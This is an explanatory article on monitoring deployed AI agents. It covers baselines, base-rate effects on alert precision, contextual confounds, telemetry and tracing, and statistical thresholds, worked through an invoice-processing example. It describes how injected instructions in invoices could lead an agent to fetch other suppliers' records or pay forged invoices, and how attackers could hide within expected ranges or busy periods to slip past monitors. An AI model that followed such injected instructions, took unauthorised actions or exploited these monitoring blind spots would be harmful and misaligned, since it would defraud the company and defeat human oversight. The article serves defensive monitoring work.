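# Monitoring AI agents in deployment: detecting abnormal behaviour and avoiding false alarms caused by context

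## What monitoring an agent involves, and why false alarms outnumber real ones

Monitoring an AI agent in deployment means recording what it does while it works for real users, comparing the record with its normal behaviour, and deciding whether any difference needs attention. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps, using tools. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database search or a function that sends an e-mail, and each use of one is a tool call.

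Because agents act, their failures can do damage directly. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* notes that an agent may have moved money or deleted a record before anyone looks at its work. The paper calls for automated systems that monitor an agent while it runs and, when something looks wrong, stop it or call in a person. It also warns that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm the people who receive its alerts, or can miss critical failures.

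The example here is a company that uses an agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The agent opens an invoice and finds the matching purchase order. It then checks the amounts and bank details against the supplier's system through an API (an interface that lets one program request data from another), and enters the invoice in the ledger for payment. A session is the work on one invoice, from the request to the last action. The trajectory is the sequence of the model's reasoning, its actions and the observations the tools return.

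The operator sees this activity only through telemetry, which is the logs, metrics and traces that a running system emits. A trace is a linked, timed record of all the operations in one session, so that someone can follow an invoice from the first request to the ledger entry. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports on a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by the vendor Salt Labs, in which only 12.5% said that they could consistently trace the complete path of every agent.

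The monitor compares new behaviour with a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour learned from past sessions or specified in advance. For the invoice agent, the baseline might be as simple as "about 12 tool calls per invoice". An anomaly is a deviation from the baseline, and may be a fault, an attack, misbehaviour by the agent, or nothing of importance. Context means the conditions under which the agent acted, including server load, the network, the hardware, the software version, the assigned task and other activity on the same machines.

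### Anomaly detection and misuse detection

Computer security has long had two ways of finding bad behaviour in a stream of records. Misuse detection, also known as signature detection, looks for patterns already known to be bad. For the invoice agent, a rule might raise an alert whenever the agent sends a supplier's bank details to an address outside the company. Anomaly detection uses a model of normal behaviour and flags whatever departs from it.

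The trade-off between misuse rules and anomaly detection is old and fairly stable. Beznosov (2012), in the university lecture *Intrusion Detection*, says that misuse rules usually have a very low false positive rate but catch only known attacks. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks, or the abuse of a privilege that the user legitimately holds. However, its alerts are hard to explain, its training data may be inadequate, and a patient attacker can train it to treat malicious activity as normal.

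Beznosov also describes specification-based detection, in which the operator writes down a program's correct operations and treats everything else as an attack. This suits a program with a fixed routine, but an agent chooses its own steps. A tight specification will therefore flag many harmless improvisations, while a loose one will miss a harmful session made up entirely of permitted actions. For example, an agent that acts on a forged invoice and pays into a new bank account may make only permitted tool calls.

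Anomalies come in three forms, which Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, separate as follows:

- A point anomaly is a single observation that is unusual against all the rest of the data. A session with 900 tool calls, when no other invoice has needed more than 40, is one.
- A contextual anomaly is unusual only under particular conditions. Twenty-four tool calls per invoice may be normal on the last working day of the month and abnormal on the ninth.
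- A collective anomaly is a group of related observations that is unusual as a group, although each member is ordinary. The agent might change a supplier's bank details, release a payment, and then restore the old details. All three actions occur in legitimate sessions, but not in that order around one payment.

For contextual anomalies, Chandola and colleagues divide the data into contextual attributes, which set the conditions, and behavioural attributes, which the monitor judges under those conditions. Their example is a temperature of 35°F, which is normal in winter but anomalous in summer. A monitor can find a contextual anomaly only if the data include the contextual attributes, so an operator who logs the number of tool calls without the date, load or software version cannot detect these anomalies with any detector.

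### The morning the tool calls doubled

One morning the invoice agent's average rises from 12 tool calls per invoice to 24. The monitor raises an alert, which is correct in the narrow sense that the average has moved away from its baseline. At least five different events could have caused the increase.

| Possible cause | How it doubles the tool calls | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop | The agent misreads a tool's reply and keeps repeating the same look-up | Stop the sessions and repair the fault |
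| Injected instructions | Text hidden in incoming invoices tells the agent to fetch other suppliers' records | Stop the agent and treat the case as an attack |
| Slow supplier API | Requests time out and the agent sends each one again | Leave the agent running and contact the supplier |
| Month-end load | Suppliers send long invoices with many more lines to check | None |
| New model version | The updated model checks every amount twice | Decide whether to keep the extra check, then revise the baseline |

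The responses range from doing nothing to shutting the agent down, and the number 24 is the same in every row. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty exact. Let *x* stand for the observation that the calls have doubled, and compare two of the causes:

$$\frac{P(\text{injection}\mid x)}{P(\text{slow API}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid \text{injection})}{P(x\mid \text{slow API})}\times\frac{P(\text{injection})}{P(\text{slow API})}$$

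The last fraction is the odds before anyone looked at the count, and the fraction before it is the weight of the evidence. If an injection and a slow API are equally likely to produce a doubling, that weight is 1 and the odds do not change. The operator knows that something happened but has learned nothing about which of the two caused it.

Other records can make some explanations more likely than others. Identical requests suggest a slow API if each follows a timeout, but a loop if each follows a successful reply. Requests for suppliers unrelated to the invoice would be a strong sign of injected instructions. A simple counter of tool calls discards the data needed to make these distinctions.

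The slow API, the month-end load and the new model version are contextual confounds. A contextual confound is a condition other than the agent's own misbehaviour that shifts a monitored signal, so that normal behaviour looks abnormal or abnormal behaviour looks normal. As an example of the second case, suppose the operator knows that month-end invoices need about 24 calls and adjusts the monitor accordingly. If an agent follows injected instructions that day and makes 12 extra calls on a short invoice, its call count still falls within the expected range.

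A confound and a real fault can also occur together. For example, a slow API may trigger a runaway loop in an agent that has no limit on its retries. Although the slow API started the loop, the operator still needs to fix the agent.

### The base-rate calculation

Even a monitor with good test results can produce alerts that are almost all false, because truly abnormal sessions are rare. Four quantities are enough to show this. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are truly abnormal. Recall is the share of truly abnormal sessions that trigger an alert, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable sessions that trigger one. Precision is the share of alerts that concern truly abnormal sessions, which is what the person reading the alerts cares about. Bayes' rule connects them:

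$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{recall}\times\text{base rate}}{\text{recall}\times\text{base rate}+\text{false positive rate}\times(1-\text{base rate})}$$

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring of language models, uses the same formula to recalculate a monitor's results for the base rate expected in a given deployment.

Suppose the company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of which are abnormal, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the abnormal sessions and also flags 1% of the other 99,990, which is about 1,000 false alarms. Precision is 9 divided by roughly 1,009, or about 0.9%, so someone who opens alerts at random will read more than a hundred, on average, for each real one.

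| False positive rate | True alerts per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | about 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |
| 0.009% | 9 | about 9 | about 50% |

To make an alert as likely to be true as false, the operator must cut the false positive rate to about 0.009%, or one flagged session in every 11,000 acceptable ones. Better recall hardly helps, because catching all 10 abnormal sessions at a 1% false positive rate would only raise precision from 0.9% to about 1.0%.

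The argument comes from intrusion detection, a branch of computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) imagines a small installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which shows up in ten records. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the figure is still 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even when the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its value more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

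He acknowledged that the base rate was his own reasonable guess and that he had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting the device well before half its alarms were false. When he compared published detectors with his requirement, the anomaly-based ones had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high, while some signature-based ones came close. That comparison is weak evidence about the methods because it rested on three studies, only one of which tested purely statistical anomaly detection, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.

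His worry about the unit of analysis also applies to agents. A false positive rate means little unless one knows what the monitor is judging. If it judges each tool call separately, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each and independent errors, an acceptable invoice session of 12 calls has an 11% chance of raising at least one false alarm. That is more than 11,000 falsely flagged sessions a day.

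Detectors recently tested on agents also lose precision when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of about 0.97 to 0.99 for detectors of failed runs, on a test pool in which 144 of 165 runs had failed. No real deployment fails that often, as the paper notes. For a detector that combines two signals, with a recall of 0.632 and a false positive rate of 10%, the paper gives a calculated precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% do. At the invoice company's base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same detector would raise about 1,600 false alerts for each true one.

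*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for agents that follow an attacker's instructions. One of them, LR-C, has an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked trajectory a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Despite this fairly high score, LR-C's precision was 0.076 when 2% of trajectories contained attacks, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its calculated precision is 0.004 when 0.1% of trajectories contain attacks. A detector based on a recurrent neural network had a higher precision at 2%, 0.238, but it caught only 68% of attacks when its threshold was meant to catch 80%.

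In the same work, LR-C's precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.117 when all the clean trajectories were plainly benign, and 0.039 when all of them were hard negatives, meaning they were difficult to distinguish from attacks. The false positive rate in the formula therefore depends on the mix of ordinary work as well as on the detector, and an operator whose agents do a lot of odd but legitimate work should expect the lower precision.

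The proportion of false alarms also depends on what the operator counts as truly abnormal. If every botched invoice counts, the base rate may be 1% or more. At 1%, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of about 48%. If only attacks and serious misbehaviour count, the base rate may be lower than ten sessions in 100,000. Salt Labs found that about half of its respondents had confirmed or suspected at least one unauthorised action by an agent in the past year, but this is a share of organisations, not a rate per session.

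Contextual confounds add to the false alarms because they affect many sessions at once. Suppose the slow supplier API affects 20,000 of the day's 100,000 sessions and the monitor flags every one. The remaining acceptable sessions add about 800 ordinary false alarms. The nine or ten true alerts are then mixed with about 20,800 false ones, and precision falls below 0.05%. A false positive rate averaged over a month without such an event would not predict this surge.

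Closing all 20,000 alerts at once would also dismiss about two of the day's ten abnormal sessions, if real problems fall evenly across sessions. An attacker may also deliberately act when false alarms are common. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm during a facility's normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

Still, the gain from handling context well is large. If known confounds cause 900 of the 1,000 false alarms on an ordinary day, and the operator can recognise them without losing a true alert, precision rises from 0.9% to about 8%. That is the same improvement as a tenfold cut in the false positive rate, and it doesn't require the detector to get better at recognising bad behaviour. This is why a conditional baseline, which defines what is normal in the current context, is attractive.

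### How unsettled "normal" still is

All of this assumes that the operator has a usable baseline. Chandola and colleagues list reasons why a baseline is hard to establish in any field: the boundary between normal and abnormal is rarely sharp, normal behaviour changes over time, and adversaries adapt in order to look normal. Agents add to the difficulty because security teams built their baselines around people, who keep fairly regular hours and use a familiar set of applications. *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a TechRadar opinion article by a security executive at the vendor Exabeam, points out that an agent may legitimately work at 3 a.m. and call dozens of services within seconds, either of which would look suspicious in an employee's account.

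An agent's assigned task is more useful for judging its behaviour than its account's usual activity. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* explains that an agent may open a system that the person who assigned the task never uses, and only the task shows whether it had a reason to. Short-lived agents are even harder to monitor. One security chief gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where a team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

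That article covers a survey by Abnormal AI, a security company, for its *2026 State of Behavioral Security Report*. Nearly half of the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, and about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. The company's announcement, in NewsBreak's *New Research from Abnormal AI Finds Nearly Half of Security Teams*, gives the first figure as 46%. Few respondents chose anything in between, which is odd for a question of degree. Organisations may really be that divided, or respondents may have understood "baseline" differently.

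Other answers from the survey seem inconsistent with these. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining 'normal' agent behavior*, which dates the survey report to November, gives the sample as 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. It adds that 87% of teams claim to have behavioural baselining mostly or fully in operation, though that question covered users and systems in general. Only about half of the respondents said they kept baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. Yet about 72% thought they were better prepared to spot unusual behaviour from non-human identities (software accounts, including agents) than from people.

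These are security staff's opinions about their own organisations, not measurements of false positive rate or recall. The sponsor also has an interest in the result. Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite* (2026) describes the company's product for detecting unexpected behaviour in agents, and a finding that customers cannot define normal behaviour helps to sell it. The survey is reasonable evidence that the people responsible disagree about whether they have the problem under control, but weak evidence for the exact percentages.

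Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many companies lack a good inventory of their agents, and that current detection tools focus more on human behaviour. She advises companies to find all their agents first, then give each one an owner, who should set its baseline. The respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as the obstacles to wider baselining. Just over half said their organisations typically needed at least four hours after detecting a behavioural anomaly of any kind to finish investigating and repairing it, which is too long for any team to spend on each of a thousand alerts a day.

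## Recording what the agent did and the conditions it acted under

The operator of the invoice agent needs records of both the agent's behaviour and the conditions around it to tell a slow supplier API from a runaway loop. These records have to exist before the alert, because nobody can work out yesterday's queue length or packet loss from the ledger.

### The two lists

| Behaviour to record | What it shows about the invoice agent |
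|---|---|
| Tool calls, with their arguments, order and timing | Whether the agent repeated one look-up or made many different ones |
| Steps and tokens (the fragments of text in which providers measure a model's work) | How much the model did, even when it called no tool |
| Errors and retries | Whether a repeated request followed a timeout or a successful reply |
| Data read and written | Whether the agent opened the records of suppliers unrelated to the invoice |
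| Credentials used | Which account's permissions allowed each action |

| Context to record | What it can explain |
|---|---|
| Request rate, queue length and number of concurrent sessions | Delays caused by the volume of work |
| The model provider's latency and rate-limit replies (refusals sent when a customer exceeds its quota) | Slow steps and repeated model calls |
| Packet loss and round-trip time | Timeouts caused by the network |
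| CPU and memory use, with the limits on each | Slow or failed tools on an overloaded machine |
| Model, prompt and tool versions, with the time of each release | A lasting change in how the agent works |
| Scheduled jobs | A backup or month-end run on the same machines |
| The assigned task, and whose authority the agent used | Access to a system that the agent does not normally open |

The useful measurements within each row vary by agent. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, suggests measuring outbound e-mail volume for a customer-support agent, commands executed for a coding agent, and query volume for a data-analysis agent. For the invoice agent, an operator might add the number of bank details changed and the value of payments released.

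AWS also lists monitoring only the infrastructure as a common mistake. *AI agent observability*, from the monitoring vendor Sentry, gives an example of what this misses. Ordinary monitoring shows that a request succeeded in 4.2 seconds, but during that request the agent made five model calls, and at the third it picked the wrong tool, received outdated information and summarised it accurately.

### Joining the records

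The agent's own program can log its tool calls, but queue lengths, network measurements and release times sit in other systems. A trace identifier connects many of these records. When a session starts, the program creates a random identifier and attaches it to every request, and each component that handles a request copies the identifier into its own log. Each timed operation in the trace is a span. A span has its own identifier and also holds the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it, so the spans of one invoice form a tree:

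```
invoke_agent  invoice-agent
├── chat          (model call)
├── execute_tool  find_purchase_order     success
├── chat          (model call)
├── execute_tool  get_supplier_account    timeout
├── execute_tool  get_supplier_account    success
├── chat          (model call)
└── execute_tool  enter_in_ledger         success
```

In this trace, the agent requests the supplier's account a second time after a timeout, as it would with a slow API. Some detectors, including Google's layered detector, read traces like this directly.

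Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry* documentation describes how a company can route its model requests through Cloudflare's gateway and send a trace identifier and a parent span identifier in the request headers. The gateway then attaches its own span to the company's trace. If any component drops the identifier, the trace breaks at that point. This easily happens when one program leaves work in a queue for another, so the sender should write the identifier into the queued message. A supplier's system outside the company may ignore the identifier, leaving the operator with only the agent's record of the exchange.

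One session can also produce several traces, for example when an invoice waits overnight for a manager's approval. The monitoring vendor Honeycomb requires a conversation identifier on every agent span so its software can group a session's traces.

The program can record the task, the agent's version and the user's name directly on the session's spans. Packet loss and CPU use are measured per network link or machine, so the monitor has to match them to the session by machine name and time. Clock errors can make this match inaccurate.

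Suppose the company replaces version 40 of the agent with version 41 at 10:00:00. Fifteen seconds earlier, a session on version 40 falls into a look-up loop on a machine whose clock runs 30 seconds fast.

| Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Loop starts, on version 40 | 9:59:45 | 10:00:15 |
| Version 41 goes live | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 |

A monitor that matches alerts to releases by time will link this alert to version 41, because the loop seems to start 15 seconds after that release. If the engineers then roll back, they will restore the faulty version.

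If the program had recorded the version on every span, the monitor could have found it without using the clock. A burst of packet loss has no such label, so the monitor has to match it to sessions by time. If 100,000 sessions a day are spread evenly, about 35 start in any half minute, so a 30-second clock error across all the agent's machines puts about 35 sessions on the wrong side of every change in conditions. The Network Time Protocol usually keeps the clocks of servers in one data centre within milliseconds of each other. The trace can also reveal clock errors. If the ledger's log shows a request arriving before the agent sent it, at least one of the two clocks is wrong.

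### Which agent acted, and for whom

Many agents work under the login of the employee who started them. The ledger checks a program's credentials and logs the account they belong to. If M. Ortiz's account is used to change a supplier's bank details at 14:02, the log entry is the same whether Ortiz or an agent made the change. The permissions are valid in both cases, and the network address also matches if the agent runs on Ortiz's laptop. The account's history then mixes Ortiz's work with the agent's, which makes it an unreliable baseline for both and can set off alerts about Ortiz.

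The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and a credential that names both the agent and the person who delegated the task. The same applies when one agent starts another. Honeycomb advises giving each sub-agent a distinct name and having the calling agent record the hand-off. Honeycomb displays an unnamed sub-agent's spans as "Unknown".

A name in the telemetry is weaker evidence of an agent's identity than a credential, because the program usually supplies the name itself and a compromised agent could give another agent's name. The newsletter of the vendor TinyFish makes the related point that having an agent identifier doesn't prove who authorised the agent. It cites a scan of roughly 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents, none of which had authentication. The figure is second-hand, but an operator can easily test its own servers for authentication.

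Short-lived agents can finish before a monitor or an investigator looks for them. The 30-second agent in Help Net Security's example is especially hard to trace if someone created it for a single job, or if it ran several layers deep in another process. A monitor that lists the running processes once a minute has a 50% chance of seeing a process that lasts 30 seconds. By the time someone investigates the network traffic, the process and perhaps the whole virtual machine are gone, along with any telemetry the agent had not yet sent.

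The operator has to log the start and end of every process as they happen, along with its parent process, the program that launched it. An investigator can then trace an unexplained connection to a process, and from there through its parents to a known agent and its task. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so each entry also needs the machine's name and the process's start time.

Records from outside the agent help when its own are missing or unreliable. AWS recommends a service that analyses logs of API calls, network flows and domain-name look-ups. The operator does not have to build any of these logs into the agent. When an agent is under suspicion, AWS advises saving its memory, active sessions and pending operations before revoking its credentials, because stopping the agent can destroy evidence.

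### The OpenTelemetry conventions

These records are easier to join if every program uses the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides common formats for logs, metrics and traces, and its semantic conventions define the field names. The conventions for generative AI are usable but unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the vendor TrueFoundry, that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had the status "Development", which means they can change, and the new repository had no official release.

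The conventions already cover much of the behaviour list. Before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defined operations for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. Its fields record the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation identifier, the requested model, the tokens used and the type of any error. Wang's later account adds planning and memory operations. It also describes conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. These conventions pass the trace identifier from the agent to the tool's server.

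They cover less of the context the agent acted in. The version fields and latency metrics help, but most of the load, network and hardware measurements have to come from ordinary system monitoring. The agent's version is useful only if the operator changes it whenever the prompt or a tool changes, because otherwise two different behaviours share one label.

The largest omission from the conventions is authority. TinyFish reviewed them around version 1.40 and found no field for who authorised the agent, whether policy permitted a tool call, or whether a person approved it. The conventions record token use but not whether anyone enforced a spending limit. Wang's August summary mentions no such fields either. Operators can add their own fields, as Cloudflare's gateway does when it copies a user ID and team name from a request header onto the span. However, other companies' tools will not recognise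 these fields, and they are reliable evidence only if a trusted component fills them in.

Even a complete set of names would not by itself produce any records. Wang points out that spans appear only where a framework or added code emits them, and that they do not reveal a model's private reasoning. A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses tools that run locally. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), adding this code for each new framework takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work while engineers review the plan and the resulting code.

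Changes to field names can also cause monitoring errors. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor's history of the conventions, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry told existing software to keep emitting the old names by default, so a company may have both in use. The security practitioner Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, warns that a dashboard that filters on one name may silently lose part of its data after an update. If an invoice agent's tool calls seem to halve overnight, the only cause may be a change in field names. Fngi recommends converting all names to one form on export and regularly checking that the dashboard still covers all the data it should.

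### Fragmented logs and other barriers

The fullest account of what practitioners find difficult about monitoring is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March as AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Under operational monitoring, which checks whether a system keeps up consistent service across its infrastructure, the only barrier it lists is fragmented logging. The parts of a system run on separate machines and keep separate logs, which have to be gathered before anyone can read a session as a whole. One paper it cites adds that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of all the agents in a large system at the same instant.

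Several of their other findings affect the same records:

- Agent identifiers are neither standardised nor mature. One proposal they cite would extend OAuth 2.0, the usual protocol for authorising programs, with credentials specific to agents.
- No single party has all the information. The invoice company sees a slow reply from its model provider, while only the provider sees the queue behind it. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.
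- Monitoring costs money and staff time, and workshop participants singled out long agent tasks as a strain on resources.
- Participants also said that organisations make too little use of the telemetry they already collect.

The workshops were a good way to learn what problems concern practitioners, but they could not show how often fragmented logs cause an investigation to fail. NIST's staff worked from notes rather than recordings, and the report does not measure failure rates. Relatively few of the comments and papers dealt with operational monitoring, so the report may list few problems with it mainly because it has received little attention.

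### Prompts, privacy and sampling

The most revealing record is the full text of the model's inputs and outputs. If a forged invoice contains hidden instructions, a reviewer can read them in that text, whereas the tool calls show only what the agent did as a result. But invoices also contain names, addresses and bank details, so storing every prompt creates another copy of that data that could be stolen.

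Volume is a further objection. An agent usually sends the whole history again at each model call, so a log of every input repeats the early messages many times. If each step adds *m* tokens and the session has *n* model calls, the log holds

$$m+2m+\dots+nm=\frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 13 calls and 1,000 tokens per step, that comes to 91,000 tokens, against 13,000 if the program stores each message once. At roughly four bytes per token and 100,000 sessions a day, the difference is between about 36 and 5 gigabytes daily.

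OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version of the conventions, required software that captures prompts to include a way to turn capture off, partly because of privacy and data size. Capture is now off by default. TinyFish describes two ways to turn it on. The program can put the text on the span, or it can store the text elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. The second suits the invoice company better because the company can restrict access to the text and delete it early while everyone on the monitoring team can still see the trace. The company can also remove bank details before the telemetry leaves its network.

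Dropping the text does not make the rest of the log anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user, even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing. Dropping the arguments of tool calls too would keep more data out of the log, but the operator could no longer tell one look-up repeated twelve times from twelve different ones. As a compromise, the operator can replace each sensitive value with a keyed hash, a code computed from the value and a secret key. Equal values give equal codes, so repeats remain visible. A hash without a key is unsafe for account numbers, because an attacker can hash every possible number and compare the results with the log.

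Many operators cut costs by sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. For averages this works well: 1% of 100,000 sessions is still 1,000, enough to estimate the usual number of tool calls. Rare events suffer badly. If the operator keeps each session with probability *p*, and *k* sessions in a day are abnormal, the chance of keeping at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 10 abnormal sessions a day, a 10% sample of sessions contains at least one of them on 65% of days, and a 1% sample does so on fewer than 10% of days. A monitor with 90% recall that runs on only a 10% sample detects 9% of all abnormal sessions on average. Its precision stays about the same, so reviewers could not see the loss from the alerts alone.

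Sampling individual tool calls is even worse. The earlier example of a collective anomaly consisted of three calls around one payment, and a 10% sample of calls would keep all three only once in 1,000 times. The operator should therefore keep or drop whole sessions.

The timing of the sampling decision also matters. OpenTelemetry lists five fields that software should supply at the start of a span to help with sampling: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. All five are available before anything has gone wrong, and none distinguishes an attacked session from a clean one. An operator that waits until a session ends can keep every session with errors or unusual length, but must store all the data until then. A session that pays a forged invoice may still finish quickly and without errors, and this rule would treat it like any ordinary session.

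Storing sessions selectively also distorts the baseline. Suppose 2% of sessions contain an error, and the operator keeps all of those and 10% of the rest. Errors then appear in about 17% of the stored sessions. To recover the true rate, the operator has to count each stored session without an error ten times.

The safest arrangement for the invoice company is to run the monitor on every session before discarding anything, and to keep a compact record of each session's tool names, hashed arguments, times, tokens, errors, versions and identities. It can keep the full text for a short period, and longer for sessions that raise an alert. If someone discovers an attack months later in a session that raised no alert, the company will know which tools the agent called but may no longer have the instructions that led it to call them.

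## Setting baselines and thresholds for numerical metrics

The operator of the invoice agent has to choose a baseline and a threshold for each numerical metric: tokens, tool calls, latency (the time a request takes) and cost. The threshold is the distance from the baseline at which the monitor raises an alert. Most methods for choosing these values come from factory quality control. They differ in how much history they need and which deviations they miss.

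### Fixed limits

A fixed limit raises an alert whenever a value exceeds a constant. The invoice company might allow at most 40 supplier look-ups per invoice. The rule needs no history, anyone can see why it fired, and an attacker cannot loosen it by slowly changing what looks normal. It suits events that should never happen. Its weakness is that a value can rise gradually for months without exceeding the limit.

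Some operators set the limit as a multiple of the average. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests initial limits of five times the session average for tokens, three times the baseline rate for tool calls, twice the historical average for the cost of a multi-agent workflow, and a doubling of memory use within an hour. These limits would catch a severe runaway loop. But on the morning when the invoice agent's tool calls rose from 12 to 24, the tool-call limit would have been 36, so it would have missed the increase even if injected instructions had caused it.

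### Z-scores and robust z-scores

A z-score measures how far a value lies from the average, in units of the usual spread:

$$z=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the past values and *s* is their standard deviation, often written σ (sigma). The common three-sigma rule raises an alert when *z* is above 3 or below −3. If the data follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the rule flags 0.27% of ordinary values.

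The three-sigma rule can miss outliers when the history used to set the baseline includes them. A large outlier raises the standard deviation, which lowers its own z-score. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) state in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* that no z-score among *n* values can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. For ten values, this limit is 2.85, so the three-sigma rule cannot flag any of them, however extreme.

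They recommend a robust z-score, which measures how far a value lies from the median instead of the mean. Its unit of spread is the MAD (median absolute deviation), the median distance of the values from their own median:

$$M=\frac{0.6745\,(x-\text{median})}{\text{MAD}}$$

The constant 0.6745 puts *M* on roughly the same scale as *z* for normal data. The suggested rule is to alert when *M* is above 3.5 or below −3.5. The median and the MAD remain usable even when nearly half of the historical values are wrong.

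The next table shows both scores for the invoice agent's average tokens per invoice, in thousands, on 16 working days. On day 7 some sessions fell into a loop. On day 11 a new version began to check some amounts twice, which added about 4,000 tokens per invoice. Both scores use days 1 to 10 as the baseline. The last column shows CUSUM, a running total that starts on day 11.

| Day | Tokens (thousands) | Z-score | Robust z-score | CUSUM |
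|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | −0.27 | 0.00 | |
| 2 | 87 | −0.57 | −1.01 | |
| 3 | 92 | −0.07 | 0.67 | |
| 4 | 89 | −0.37 | −0.34 | |
| 5 | 95 | 0.23 | 1.69 | |
| 6 | 88 | −0.47 | −0.67 | |
| 7 | 120 | 2.74 | 10.12 (alert) | |
| 8 | 90 | −0.27 | 0.00 | |
| 9 | 85 | −0.77 | −1.69 | |
| 10 | 91 | −0.17 | 0.34 | |
| 11 | 94 | 0.13 | 1.35 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 93 | 0.03 | 1.01 | 4.0 |
| 13 | 96 | 0.33 | 2.02 | 8.5 |
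| 14 | 92 | −0.07 | 0.67 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 96 | 0.33 | 2.02 | 13.5 |
| 16 | 94 | 0.13 | 1.35 | 16.0 (alert) |

The z-score raises no alert because day 7 increases the standard deviation to 10,000 tokens, which puts the upper limit at about 122,600. A second day of looping would not trigger one either. The median is 90,000 and the MAD is 2,000, so the robust limit is about 100,400. If the operator removed day 7 from the baseline by hand, the ordinary z-score for that day would be 10.4, but the operator would need to know in advance which days to remove.

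The robust score doesn't work well for counts that are usually the same. If most sessions have no retries, the MAD of retries is zero and the formula divides by zero. A fixed limit works better for these counts.

### CUSUM and moving averages

Neither score reacts to the new version, because no single day from 11 to 16 is unusual. Yet at 100,000 sessions a day, 4,000 extra tokens per invoice come to 400 million a day. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they become too large to be chance:

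$$C_i=\max\left(0,\;C_{i-1}+\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}-k\right)$$

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of how far each day's value is above the baseline mean μ, measured in standard deviations σ. The chart subtracts an allowance *k* from each day's deviation, so ordinary variation brings the total back to zero. It raises an alert when the total exceeds a threshold *h*. A second total tracks falls in the same way. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, states that the best value of *k* is half the shift to be detected. For a shift of one standard deviation, a common choice is *k* = 0.5 with *h* = 5.

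The table uses the median, 90,000, as μ. Dividing the MAD by 0.6745 gives a σ of about 3,000. In thousands of tokens, the allowance is 1.5 and the threshold is 15. Day 11 adds 94 − 90 − 1.5 = 2.5 to the total, which passes 15 on day 16. The total rose above zero on day 11, so the operator can compare that date with the release log. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter on quality control, gives a formula for estimating the new level from the total. Here the estimate is 90 + 1.5 + 16/6 thousand, or about 94,200 tokens.

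An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) does a similar job by smoothing the series:

$$Z_i=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)Z_{i-1}$$

It starts at μ. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value gives old observations more influence. The monitor alerts when $Z_i$ leaves the range

$$\mu\pm L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2i}\right]}$$

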